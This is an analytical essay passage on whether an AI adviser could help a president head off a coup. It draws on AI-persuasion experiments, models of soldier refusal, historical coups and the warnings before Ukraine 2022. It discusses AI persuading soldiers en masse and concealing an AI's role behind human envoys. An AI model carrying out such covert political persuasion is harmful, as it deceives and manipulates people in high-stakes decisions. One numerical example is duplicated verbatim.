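The president's reputation for dividing people might help her make the generals distrust one another. Wallsh and colleagues quote the ancient strategist Sun Tzu's advice to make allies suspicious of one another, which doesn't require anyone to accept an offer. If A learns that B spent an hour with the president, he may wonder what B agreed to, even if B agreed to nothing. But generals who know about her adviser will expect such tricks. They could agree at the start to tell one another whenever she approaches them, and then each meeting would remind them that she was trying to break them up.

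### The president's own coalition

The president can lose supporters too. She depends on the courts, most of the press and the officials who run the budget, and the generals can make offers to any of them. Her concessions can also drive supporters away. If she wins over a general with the interior ministry, the party ally who expected to run it may start listening to the other side. Her adviser could watch for the supporter closest to leaving, as it does with the generals.

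Her supporters must also consider what happens after she wins. Suppose the president has a strength of 5, her civilian allies have 4 and the generals have 3. She and her allies could remove the generals, but the allies would then be alone with someone stronger than they are. Far-sighted allies will therefore want the generals to stay as a counterweight. The generals have the same reason not to join the allies against her. She can therefore remain in office without winning anyone over, as long as nobody expects the balance to change.

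A powerful adviser may give the generals a reason to join the allies. Suppose her strength has grown to 6 and everyone expects it to reach 8, while the generals and the allies have 7 between them. The generals used to refuse to move against her because the allies could remove them afterwards. If the generals now expect her to remove them anyway, they have little to lose by joining the allies while the two groups together are still stronger than she is.

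## Persuading soldiers and police not to use force

The generals can't seize the capital without colonels to pass on their orders, crews for the tanks and soldiers willing to point rifles at a crowd. If the president can't win over any of the generals, she might still persuade the people under them to stay in barracks or to fire over the crowd's heads.

An AI system that served strictly as an adviser would only suggest what she should say to soldiers and police. But she could also let it talk to soldiers directly, in thousands of private conversations at once, which no human envoy could do. The generals could use a similar system to persuade the police who guard her.

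### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence that AI can out-persuade skilled people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and registered each design before collecting data. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

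The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, and could earn bonuses. They moved participants 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. Among participants who began opposed to the proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

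Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7p over the control group, while the AI increased it by about 21p, more than three times as much.

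In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes AI persuasive, using 19 models and 76,977 British adults. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, and extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. Both methods also tended to make the models less accurate. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model making so many claims may run out of reliable ones.

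Giving a model personal information about a participant added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, so a president's AI might not gain much by tailoring its arguments to each soldier. A conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so the AI would be less persuasive if it could only broadcast messages.

The effects fade, too. In the 2025 study, about 40% of one model's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. By then, the researchers could detect no effect of the human persuaders, and no effect of the AI on a new decision about donating.

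This creates a timing problem for a president with six weeks' warning. If her AI talks to the soldiers straight away, more than half of the effect may be gone by the night of the coup. If it waits until that night, the generals may have taken the soldiers' phones. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but no one has tested this.

### What a barracks changes

The participants were volunteers under no orders, who earned about £12 an hour and could lose at most a £1 bonus. A soldier who refuses an order may go to prison or be shot, so moving his opinion of the order by 13 points might not change what he does.

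Participants also didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI, but a soldier who gets 300-word replies in under a second will probably guess that they come from an AI. Or he may refuse to talk. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* notes that the real-world effect may depend on whether people are willing to have long, effortful conversations about politics.

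Soldiers could also catch the AI lying more easily. Participants in the 2026 experiments were bad at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive, but those claims concerned public policy. If an AI tells a soldier that the regiment across the road has refused to move, he can check by looking.

How much persuading a soldier helps the president depends on what the generals need him to do. Suppose, generously, that her AI persuades each soldier with probability 0.48, the rate among initial opponents in the experiment. A tank with a crew of four then has a 93% chance of containing at least one man who won't cooperate, since 1 − 0.52⁴ ≈ 0.93. But among 30 riflemen facing a crowd, about 16 would still be willing to fire, and fewer than that could carry out a massacre. Persuading soldiers one at a time could do more to stop an armoured column than to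 stop a shooting, at least until the generals found replacement crews.

### Radio messages to the Lord's Resistance Army

Some good evidence on persuading armed people who face severe punishment comes from the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group that began in Uganda and later spread into neighbouring countries. The LRA abducted many of its fighters as children. From 2008, the United Nations and aid groups expanded a network of local radio stations that urged LRA members to come home. *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2020) measures how well the broadcasts worked.

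Hills and valleys block FM radio, so whether a given patch of forest can receive a station depends partly on chance features of the terrain. The researchers used this to compare places with good and bad reception as the network grew between 2008 and 2015. *Rebel radio* (2020), a summary by the American Economic Association, reports that the broadcasts led to about 1,151 fewer deaths and accounted for 297 of the 2,073 people who returned from the group in the data, or about 14%.

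These estimates depend a lot on the details of the analysis. A working-paper version, *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2018), attributes 520 returnees and more than 2,200 avoided deaths to the same broadcasts. It also cites a survey by Invisible Children, an American charity that helped build the stations, in which 89% of returnees said the messages influenced their decision to escape. Many of them would presumably have escaped anyway, which may be why that figure is so much higher than 14%. An AI that judged its success by asking soldiers what had convinced them could overestimate its influence in the same way.

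Besides making arguments, the messages explained how to surrender safely, told fighters about an amnesty, and carried the voices of parents and of former fighters who had gone home unharmed. Hearing his mother say she forgives him gives a fighter evidence that a stranger can't supply, however fluent. The messages worked better when cotton prices were high, perhaps because fighters could then earn more as civilians.

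Military force also played a part. An offensive had scattered the group in 2008, and *Encouraging Rebel Demobilization by Radio in Uganda and the D.R. Congo* (2016) describes the later broadcasts as a collaboration with military actors.

The case is also easier than the president's in one way. The messages asked rebels to give up on war and go home, which is why Ross, in *Demobilization as Defection, and Other Thoughts on Blurring Categories in Conflict*, objects to calling these departures defections. A fighter who wants to go home can slip away at night, and may be safer if nobody else knows, but a soldier who doesn't want to fire on a crowd has to refuse in front of his officer, and what the men beside him do then matters a great deal.

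### When security forces abandon a government

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Nonviolent campaigns were "forty-six times" more likely to succeed if there were large-scale defections among the security forces.

That number is a ratio of odds. Suppose that, without defections, one campaign succeeds for every four that fail, leaving partial successes aside. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives about 11.5 successes for every failure, so the chance of success rises from 20% to 92%. This makes success 4.6 times as likely, not 46 times.

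The figure also doesn't show that defections cause success. Soldiers may defect because they can see the government is about to fall. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarises research by Dworschak (2020), in which security forces "bandwagon" with an uprising if they think it is likely to win. A commenter in the online discussion *civil resistance and the 3 5 rule* similarly worries that movements may choose nonviolence when they already expect to succeed. Stephan and Chenoweth say their design can't establish causality, because it doesn't track the order of events.

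Some researchers had expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but found no statistically significant difference. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) think such results arise partly because researchers group different kinds of disloyalty together. In their data, nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides are more common in violent campaigns.

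It would be enough for the president if the generals' soldiers shirked, for example by letting trucks break down or orders get lost, even if they didn't fight for her. But these studies are about soldiers abandoning governments, so they also suggest that her own police could abandon her. If soldiers do follow the likely winner, anyone who wants them to refuse to use force has to change what they expect everyone else to do.

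### Why changing minds may not be enough

Suppose a company of 100 soldiers receives an order to fire on a crowd. Refusing is worth b to each soldier, perhaps because he would have a clear conscience, and being punished would cost him 5. The commander has only enough loyal guards to punish 10 men. If n men refuse, and n is at least 10, each faces a 10/n chance of punishment. A soldier therefore refuses when:

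b > 5 × 10/n, or equivalently n > 50/b

| Value of refusing (b) | Number of refusers he must expect, including himself |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 100, so he never refuses |
| 1 | more than 50 |
| 2 | more than 25 |
| 4 | more than 12 |
| above 5 | he refuses even if he is alone |

Private persuasion raises b, and doubling b halves the number of comrades a soldier must expect to refuse before he will refuse too. Suppose the president's AI raises b from 1 to 2 for 80 of the 100 men. Each of the 80 will refuse if he expects more than 25 refusals, and far more than 25 men agree with him. But if each thinks only a handful do, they will all fire, and the crowd will be no safer despite the persuasion.

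A public signal changes n instead. If an event leads every man to expect 60 refusals, they will all refuse even at b = 1, without any private persuasion. As with officers deciding whether to join a coup, the signal works best if it is common knowledge.

The AI could tell each soldier privately that 79 of his comrades agree with him. But he would know that the president wants him to hear this whether or not it is true, and he still wouldn't know whether the other 79 had believed what the AI told them.

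A cleverer approach would be to collect conditional promises. Each soldier would agree to refuse if at least 30 others did, and the AI would announce when enough had signed up. An AI that can hold many conversations at once is well suited to this. But it would also create a list of disloyal soldiers, which the generals would want. As with a plot, each additional person it approaches makes a leak more likely.

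### Algiers, 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, French paratroopers seized Algiers for a group of generals who wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. The generals had some of the army's best professional units, but most French soldiers in Algeria were conscripts. On the evening of 23 April, de Gaulle appeared on television in uniform and forbade every soldier to carry out the rebels' orders. Conscripts across Algeria heard the speech on transistor radios. Many then refused to cooperate with rebel officers, and by 26 April the coup was over.

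After the speech, a conscript who disobeyed a rebel colonel was following the president's orders instead of committing mutiny, and he knew that everyone else in the barracks had heard those orders. In terms of the example, de Gaulle raised n and lowered the expected punishment for refusing. The speech probably didn't change many conscripts' minds about Algeria. About three quarters of voters had backed Algerian self-determination in a referendum that January, and few conscripts can have wanted a longer war.

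De Gaulle's speech may get too much credit for the putsch's failure. Some senior commanders had wavered or refused to join before he spoke, so the putsch might have failed anyway, though more slowly.

### Spain, 1981

On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 civil guards took Spain's parliament hostage, and General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. Plotters had led other officers to believe that King Juan Carlos supported them. That evening the king and his staff telephoned regional commanders to say that he did not. Shortly after 1 a.m. he appeared on television in uniform and said he had ordered the military authorities to defend the constitutional order. Milans later withdrew his tanks, and Tejero surrendered around midday.

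Many of these officers didn't much like democracy, and the king didn't try to change their minds. He got General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, who commanded the Madrid region, to help stop the coup without changing the general's political views. In a widely repeated remark, Quintana Lacaci said he would have stormed parliament if the king had told him to.

The phone calls suggest that private messages can matter as well as public ones. Most regional commanders had stayed put for hours before the broadcast, and the calls seem to be a large part of the reason. But there were only about a dozen such commanders, and the king could settle their question in one sentence. The broadcast then gave the same answer to thousands of junior officers, whom he couldn't have phoned, and let each commander know that all the others had heard it. Historians still argue about what the king knew beforehand and why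 the broadcast came so late.

### Brazil, 2022

President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil spent months casting doubt on the country's voting machines before the October 2022 election, which he lost. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that American officials had privately urged Brazil's military leaders over the previous year to respect the result, and had warned them that supporting a coup would damage military ties with the United States.

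The former heads of the army and air force, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes and Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, later testified that Bolsonaro had discussed with them emergency measures that could have overturned the result, and that they had refused. Baptista Júnior said that the navy's commander, Almir Garnier, had offered his forces, and that a coup would probably have been attempted if Freire Gomes had agreed. Garnier denied this, but Brazil's Supreme Court convicted him and Bolsonaro in 2025.

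The three commanders could each learn where the others stood by talking privately in one room, as soldiers across a whole army can through a broadcast. Once the army refused, the navy had little to join.

It is much less clear whether the American messages changed anyone's mind. In the reported testimony, the two commanders stress that they refused to break the law, and they may well have refused without the messages. But an officer has good reason to say he was defending the constitution rather than giving in to foreign pressure. The American officials also went beyond persuasion by threatening to cut military ties, which they had the power to do.

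### What a better persuader adds

The experiments show that AI improves private persuasion, which is probably most useful when only a few people decide. Persuading one more general out of three could stop a coup, as the army's commander may have done in Brazil. But a commander is harder to reach than an ordinary soldier, has staff who will tell him what the president is trying to do, and is less likely than a paid participant in an experiment to spend 15 minutes reading an AI's arguments.

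AI looks less useful for giving the public signal. De Gaulle and Juan Carlos succeeded mostly because of their standing with the army. A superhuman speechwriter could have improved the wording, but soldiers in Algiers needed to know that the head of state had spoken and that their comrades had heard him. If the president lacks that standing, better wording may not give it to her.

Her adviser could still tell her whether to make a public appeal at all. If 80 soldiers in 100 already dislike the order, she should appeal to them on television as soon as she can. If only 15 do, and most soldiers visibly ignore her appeal, those 15 would see how few others share their view. The adviser might also know which speaker the soldiers would expect one another to obey. That could be a retired general or a bishop rather than the president.

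### Screening, isolation and punishment

The generals can respond to all of this, first by choosing soldiers who don't mind the order, as the Algiers rebels did when they led with paratroopers of the Foreign Legion. *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* (2015), based on a survey of former fighters in Colombia, finds that people who joined for ideological reasons were less likely to defect overall, and that indoctrination made those who joined for money less likely to leave. Screening lowers b, and it also weakens public signals, because a doubter in a hand-picked unit has good reason to think he is the only one.

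But a hand-picked force may be too small to hold a capital. A ruler who coup-proofs her forces may also lose their loyalty when she needs it. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, finds that security forces are more likely to defect under rulers who used a broad set of coup-proofing measures. This might help explain why regimes that look very stable sometimes collapse quickly.

Isolating soldiers hinders private persuasion more than public signals. An AI that needs a long text conversation can't persuade soldiers once an officer has collected their phones, while a whole barracks can listen to one smuggled radio. But the generals can also seize the broadcaster, and soldiers cut off from the news can't tell whether other units are refusing orders. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese armies ordered into Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters. His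 superiors replaced him and sent his army in.

Punishment works against both. In the example, doubling the penalty from 5 to 10 doubles the number of refusers that each soldier needs to expect. A soldier with b = 1 would then need to expect more than 100, which is impossible in a company of 100. The AI would have to double b to undo the change. Fear of punishment may also keep him from answering the AI at all.

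Mass refusal is harder to punish than individual refusal because the guards can't arrest everyone and may refuse too. Officers therefore have a strong reason to act before refusal spreads. A commander who shoots the first soldier to lower his rifle, in front of his unit, shows the others that they could also be shot for refusing. He would have even less to fear from persuasion if machines that cannot defect did the shooting.

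## Warnings that are ignored or disbelieved

If the president can't stop soldiers from obeying, she can still try to change the mind of the person who gives the orders. The third premise requires that her message reach him and that he believe it.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the best-documented case of a government foreseeing a rival's turn to force and telling the rival so. The United States relied on human analysts rather than an AI adviser, but it had months of warning, unusually detailed intelligence and a way to speak directly to Vladimir Putin, who would make the decision. A president who feared a coup would be unlikely to have better intelligence or more direct access to the rival.

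### From a summit to a telephone call

In the spring of 2021, Russia massed troops near Ukraine. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) reports that Avril Haines, the American director of national intelligence, thought President Vladimir Putin might be considering a limited incursion. On 13 April, President Joe Biden called Putin and offered him a summit. Nine days later, Russia announced that the troops would return to their bases. Biden and Putin met in Geneva in June, and the White House believed the crisis was over.

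The offer may not have defused anything. Perhaps Putin wanted a meeting and got one, but the deployment may also have been a rehearsal, in which case there was no invasion to prevent. In July he published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one nation, and by autumn Russia was building up its forces again.

In mid-October Biden's advisers described the Russian plan to him, using intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. They said Russia would attack on several fronts in winter, take Kyiv within days, and replace President Volodymyr Zelensky with someone friendlier. In early November Biden sent the director of the CIA, William Burns, to Moscow. Putin was isolating in Sochi because of the pandemic, so they spoke by telephone. Burns told him what American intelligence had found and what consequences he would face if he invaded. Putin replied with familiar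 complaints about NATO and Ukraine's leaders. Burns left Moscow believing that Putin had already decided to invade because Putin thought he was losing his chance to control Ukraine.

### Publishing the plan

Washington then shared its intelligence with allies and began to publish some of it. Jones describes a series of disclosures, including these:

- **3 December 2021:** Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops.
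- **14 January 2022:** Russian operatives were in place to stage an attack in eastern Ukraine and blame it on Kyiv.
- **20 January:** Russian intelligence was recruiting Ukrainian officials to take over the government. Washington named four people.
- **28 January:** Russia was building field hospitals and stockpiling blood near the border.
- **3 February:** Russia planned a fake video of a massacre, with corpses and with actors playing mourners.

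On 18 February Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack. The invasion began at 4 a.m. on 24 February.

*Deterrence by Exposure?* (Teirilä, 2024) examines whether publishing a rival's plans can make him abandon them. It compares this to crime prevention, where a would-be offender considers both the chance of getting caught and the likely punishment. The American disclosures made it certain that the world would catch Russia in the act, but for deterrence to work, Putin also had to believe that punishment would follow.

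The comparison helps explain why disclosure worked better against some plans than others. A staged massacre is useless once everyone expects it, so exposing the plan can be enough to stop it. But no one can hide an invasion by well over 100,000 troops once it starts. Putin already knew the world would see what he had done, so publishing his plan did little to change the consequences he expected.

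### Why Kyiv, Paris and Berlin had doubts

At a summit in Rome in late October, Biden shared some of the intelligence with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. When Haines briefed NATO's ambassadors in November, French and German officials pointed out that Russia had too few troops in place to occupy Ukraine. Others suspected a bluff or feared that a strong response would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

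Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) find in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* that French military intelligence had a clear picture of the build-up but disagreed about how Putin would use it. The chief of the French armed forces later said his services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options.

The French were right that invading Ukraine would bring Russia heavy losses. By August 2023, American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. But the French wrongly assumed that Putin expected such losses too. Gustafson and colleagues call this mirror imaging, which means expecting an adversary to reason as you would. An adviser could make the same mistake if it forecast a rival's choice from the real consequences instead of the ones the rival expects.

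The allies also had reasons to distrust the warnings. American and British claims about Iraqi weapons had proved false after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Washington asked the allies to trust it again but withheld much of the raw intelligence to protect its sources. Some of the dates in the warnings also passed without an attack. Officials had thought one likely on 20 January, and Biden had told allies it could come on 16 February. The head of German foreign intelligence, Bruno Kahl, reportedly told Burns there would be no invasion, and was in Ukraine when it began.

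Zelensky's doubts are harder to interpret. He reportedly told Biden in January to "calm down the messaging", because talk of war was causing panic in the markets, and estimates put the economic cost to Ukraine at more than $15 billion. He also feared that people would flee, leaving the country easier to conquer. A leader who fully believed the warning could have played it down in public for the same reasons. But an intelligence adviser close to Zelensky said the president thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing.

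Other Ukrainians took the danger more seriously. In November the head of military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, publicly forecast an attack in January or February. But Ukrainian planners expected the main assault in the Donbas, in the east, where fighting had gone on since 2014, and thought the forces north of Kyiv were a diversion. Although Burns had told Zelensky in January that Russia intended to seize Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, Russia still achieved tactical surprise there. Its forces in the north initially outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1.

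### A forecast half right

American analysts foresaw the attack, but many wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Gustafson and colleagues report that Oleksiy Danilov, secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalled being told that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. Scott Berrier, who ran the American Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight, and called this "a bad assessment".

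Gustafson and colleagues think the analysts who underestimated Ukraine may have been overcorrecting for Afghanistan, whose government had collapsed in August 2021 faster than they expected. Morale and command are much harder to measure before a battle than the number of tanks. Some critics argue that allies would have sent more weapons sooner if they had expected Ukraine to hold out.

Suppose the president's adviser correctly forecasts the generals' coup but wrongly concludes that her guards won't resist. It might then advise her to flee when she could have won by staying.

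### What disclosure achieved

After a month of briefings, the sceptical allies agreed to start planning in case the Americans were right, without having to accept the forecast. The extra time helped governments prepare sanctions and weapons deliveries. In London, intelligence strengthened the case for sending Ukraine light anti-tank missiles, which proved important in the first weeks of the war.

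Disclosure also undermined Russia's pretexts for invading. When reports of Ukrainian atrocities appeared in February, many people had already heard that Russia planned to invent some. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, a commentary from a London defence institute written as the invasion began, says this helped counter Russian disinformation. Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, thought calling Putin out in public had also delayed the attack.

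That claim is hard to test. Russia may have waited for its troops to be ready, and no one knows whether it would have used the fake video. The invasion could also explain much of the allied unity that followed, since French military intelligence accepted the forecast only the evening before the attack. The preparations are better evidence that disclosure helped, because governments made them before the invasion.

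### Why the warnings did not deter Putin

The lateness of the warnings may have made Putin harder to dissuade, but it doesn't explain why he preferred to go ahead. If he had decided by November, as Burns believed, every published disclosure came after the decision. But Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in December that Putin had not yet decided, and Gustafson and colleagues report that this view remained dominant into January. Even a leader who has decided to attack can usually still cancel, because the orders need to go out only hours beforehand.

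Another possible explanation for why the warnings didn't stop Putin from invading Ukraine is that he thought he could bear the punishment. Jones reports that he expected domestic politics to distract Germany and France. Europe depended on Russian oil and gas, Russia had built up financial reserves, and the sanctions after it seized Crimea in 2014 had been fairly mild. Biden promised much harsher sanctions, but Washington wasn't going to fight Russia over Ukraine. Teirilä cites the former American official Eric Edelman, who called disclosing intelligence the safest strategy when "playing with a weak hand".

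The most convincing explanation is that Putin expected a quick victory. Gustafson and colleagues describe Russian forces with about four days of supplies and soldiers who packed dress uniforms for a parade. Russian intelligence had found discontent with Ukraine's government, and Putin seems to have taken this as a sign that Ukrainians wouldn't fight. Officials who knew better had good reason to keep quiet. Shortly before the invasion, Putin humiliated his foreign intelligence chief on television for hesitating over a question about eastern Ukraine.

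Some invented numbers show how much this belief matters. Suppose a quick victory is worth 10 to a leader, and a long war would cost him 20. If he thinks a quick victory is 90% likely, invading is worth:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

Suppose a leader gains 10 from a quick victory and loses 20 otherwise. If he puts the chance of a quick victory at 90%, invading is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 to him. Sanctions that take away 5 reduce this to 2, so he still invades. Correcting his forecast would do more to deter him. If he put the chance at 60%, invading would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and he would stay at home even without sanctions.

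Before Russia's 2022 invasion, Washington couldn't correct Putin's belief that Ukraine would lose quickly, because most US analysts believed it too. A better adviser might have known that Kyiv would hold. CIA Director William Burns could then have told Putin so, but Putin would have expected an American official to say that whether or not it was true. Even fully informed rivals can go to war if they can't reach a deal that both trust.

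RUSI concludes that intelligence leaks alone can never deter a foreign leader, but one case can't prove that, particularly since successes would be hard to see. Teirilä points out that if Putin had backed down, the warnings would have looked false and alarmist. Ukraine would have suffered the economic damage, and many people would have blamed Washington for it.

### Warnings from the wrong messenger

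Joseph Stalin received many warnings that Germany would invade the Soviet Union in 1941. In April, Winston Churchill sent him one based on British intelligence. Stalin suspected a trick because Britain, which was fighting Germany without another great power on its side, would gain enormously from a German-Soviet war. He could expect Churchill to send such a warning whether or not it was true, so it was weak evidence that Germany would invade.

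The same reasoning doesn't excuse Stalin's response to his own spies. On 17 June 1941, his state security chief passed on a report from a source in German air force headquarters that preparations for an attack were complete. Stalin wrote an obscene note on it and called the source a "disinformer". Germany invaded five days later. Several earlier reports had named dates that passed without an attack, and Germany had spread false explanations for its troop movements, but Stalin was rejecting many sources that had no common interest in deceiving him.

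Iran and Russia faced a similar problem in early 2024, although the United States was warning them about a shared enemy, the Islamic State. When American intelligence agencies learn of a plan to kill people, they have a "duty to warn" the targets, who can include people in hostile countries. American officials say they privately warned Iran of an Islamic State attack before two bombs killed more than 90 people at a memorial ceremony in Kerman on 3 January. They say the warning was specific enough about the location to have been useful.

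On 7 March the American embassy in Moscow publicly warned that extremists planned to attack large gatherings, including concerts, within 48 hours. Washington also warned the Russian government privately. On 19 March Putin called such statements "outright blackmail" and said they were meant to frighten and destabilise Russian society. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow.

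Russia was at war with Ukraine, which the United States was arming, and it held a presidential election the week after the embassy's warning. Putin could imagine why the United States might want to frighten Russians even if there were no plot. But distrust may not have caused the failure. American officials told reporters they had named the venue, while Russian officials said the information was too general to use. Russian security services may have taken the warning seriously at first and relaxed after 48 hours passed without an attack.

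Russia had heeded a CIA warning before. In December 2017 Putin telephoned President Donald Trump to thank him for information from the agency that had helped Russia stop an attack in St Petersburg. The two countries were already on bad terms, so poor relations don't always keep a government from heeding a warning. It probably helped that the 2017 tip came privately and led to suspects the Russians could find and question.

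### When refusing to listen makes sense

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from someone who knows more but wants something different. They studied *cheap talk*, statements that the speaker can make without any sacrifice and that the listener can't check.

Suppose the risk that a coup will fail is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The president's adviser tells her the exact figure. A general wants to be as cautious as the risk justifies, but the president would like him to act as if the risk were 10 points higher. If he believed the figure she gave him, she would add 10 points to it. Expecting this, he would subtract 10, so she would add 20, and so on.

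She can credibly tell him only whether the risk is below or above 30. If she says "below", he acts as if the risk were 15, the middle of that range. If she says "above", he acts as if it were 65. When the true risk is exactly 30, she wants him to act as if it were 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so the two answers suit her equally well. She does better by saying "below" when the risk is lower than 30 and "above" when it is higher, so she has no reason to lie about which it is.

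If she wanted him to act as if the risk were at least 25 points higher than it was, he could learn nothing from her. This would be true even if her adviser knew the risk to a decimal place, because the limit comes from the conflict between her interests and his.

Great skill at persuasion can make things worse. Suppose an exposed plotter, like the one in the earlier coup example, gives his coup a 30% chance of success and will abandon it only if he thinks an amnesty is at least 40% likely to hold. Before anyone speaks to him, he thinks the amnesty is 20% likely to hold.

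The president first sends a human advocate. He knows that this advocate would convince him 80% of the time if the offer were safe and 20% of the time if it were a trap. If the advocate does convince him, the chance that the offer is safe becomes:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

That is above 40%, so he accepts. Now suppose she sends an AI system that would convince him 99% of the time whether or not the offer was safe:

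(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 20%

The rival can't treat being persuaded by the AI as evidence that its offer is safe, because he would feel just as convinced by a trap. He should refuse, even if he would have accepted the same offer from a human.

| Persuader | Convinces him if the offer is safe | Convinces him if it is a trap | Chance that it is safe once he is convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
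| Human advocate | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| More skilled advocate | 95% | 60% | about 28% |
| Superhuman persuader | 99% | 99% | 20% |

The ratio between the two middle columns is what matters. Even an extremely capable persuader would be worth hearing if it failed to persuade whenever its case was false. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, which suggests that AI persuasion may not work like that.

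Scott Alexander describes following a similar rule in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He read unorthodox books on ancient history and found them completely convincing. Then he read the rebuttals, which were just as convincing, and then the replies to those. He concluded that in a field he didn't know well, finding an argument convincing was poor evidence that it was true. He now sides with the experts in such fields, even when he can't say what is wrong with the argument against them.

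It may be difficult to feel convinced and still refuse, so a plotter who doubts his own resolve might do better not to listen at all. In the example, accepting leaves him 1.8 better off than joining the coup if the amnesty holds, and 1.2 worse off if it doesn't. If he listens to the human advocate and accepts whenever he feels convinced, he gains on average:

0.2 × 0.8 × 1.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.2 ≈ 0.10

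If he does the same with the AI, he loses on average:

0.8 × 0.99 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 0.99 × 1.8 ≈ 0.59

He should therefore take the human's call and hang up on the machine.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave another reason to hang up in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat works only if it reaches its target, so someone who can make himself unreachable may be safer from threats. If the president knows that the general has given his phone to an aide and left for the field, she can't hope to deter him by threatening prison, and she might have to choose between attacking him and giving way. But the general also won't hear a good offer or learn that the garrison has abandoned him.

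All this assumes that he knows he is dealing with a superhuman persuader. The president could conceal the AI by having a human envoy read out its words, which might work once or twice. But once people found out, they would have reason to distrust her human envoys too, and the ordinary advocate's 50% would drop towards 20%.

### Getting past a reasonable refusal

The plotter could ask for something he can check, such as proof that a foreign bank holds his pension in his own name. Suppose he thinks he would find this proof 80% of the time if the offer were safe and 5% of the time if it were a trap. Finding it would then raise his estimate that the offer is safe from 20% to 80%. The AI's eloquence no longer matters, provided that he chooses what to check and checks it himself. If the AI chooses, it can show him only the true facts that favour its case.

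Recipients of a warning can't independently check some important facts. Anyone could verify much of the Russian build-up in 2022 from commercial satellite images, but those images couldn't show what Putin intended. Sharing better evidence of his intentions might have exposed the people or intercepts that supplied it. The president has the same problem if the only way to convince a general that his plot is doomed is to reveal which of his friends informed on him.

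An action that involves sacrifice or risk can be more convincing than a statement. Zelensky seems to have reasoned this way when he asked why Washington, if the danger was so urgent, had not sent more advanced weapons much earlier. The American government's order to its citizens to leave Ukraine was stronger evidence of what it believed, because the government would have looked foolish if nothing had happened. But such actions show only that the speaker is sincere, and a sincere speaker can be wrong, as Washington was when it predicted a quick Russian victory.

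Someone whose interests are closer to the listener's can also carry the message. In the Crawford and Sobel example, an envoy who wanted the general to be only 1 point more cautious could credibly distinguish seven levels of risk instead of two. The envoy might be a retired commander whom the general trusts. The general could also have his own AI system examine the president's offer, if he was confident that she hadn't tampered with the system. Either intermediary needs good information of its own, or it can only pass on what the president says.

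The president could also build a long record of accurate warnings. Gustafson and colleagues think the Ukraine forecasts partly restored the reputation that American and British intelligence had lost over Iraq. They warn that publishing weakly supported claims could damage that reputation.

However, successful prevention can make a good record look bad. Suppose the adviser gives 20 correct warnings of coups and the president quietly stops 18 of them. Outsiders see two coups and 18 apparent false alarms, so her warnings seem right 10% of the time. She could publish the evidence from the prevented plots, but officers may suspect she invented some of it, as they may when any government announces a foiled coup.

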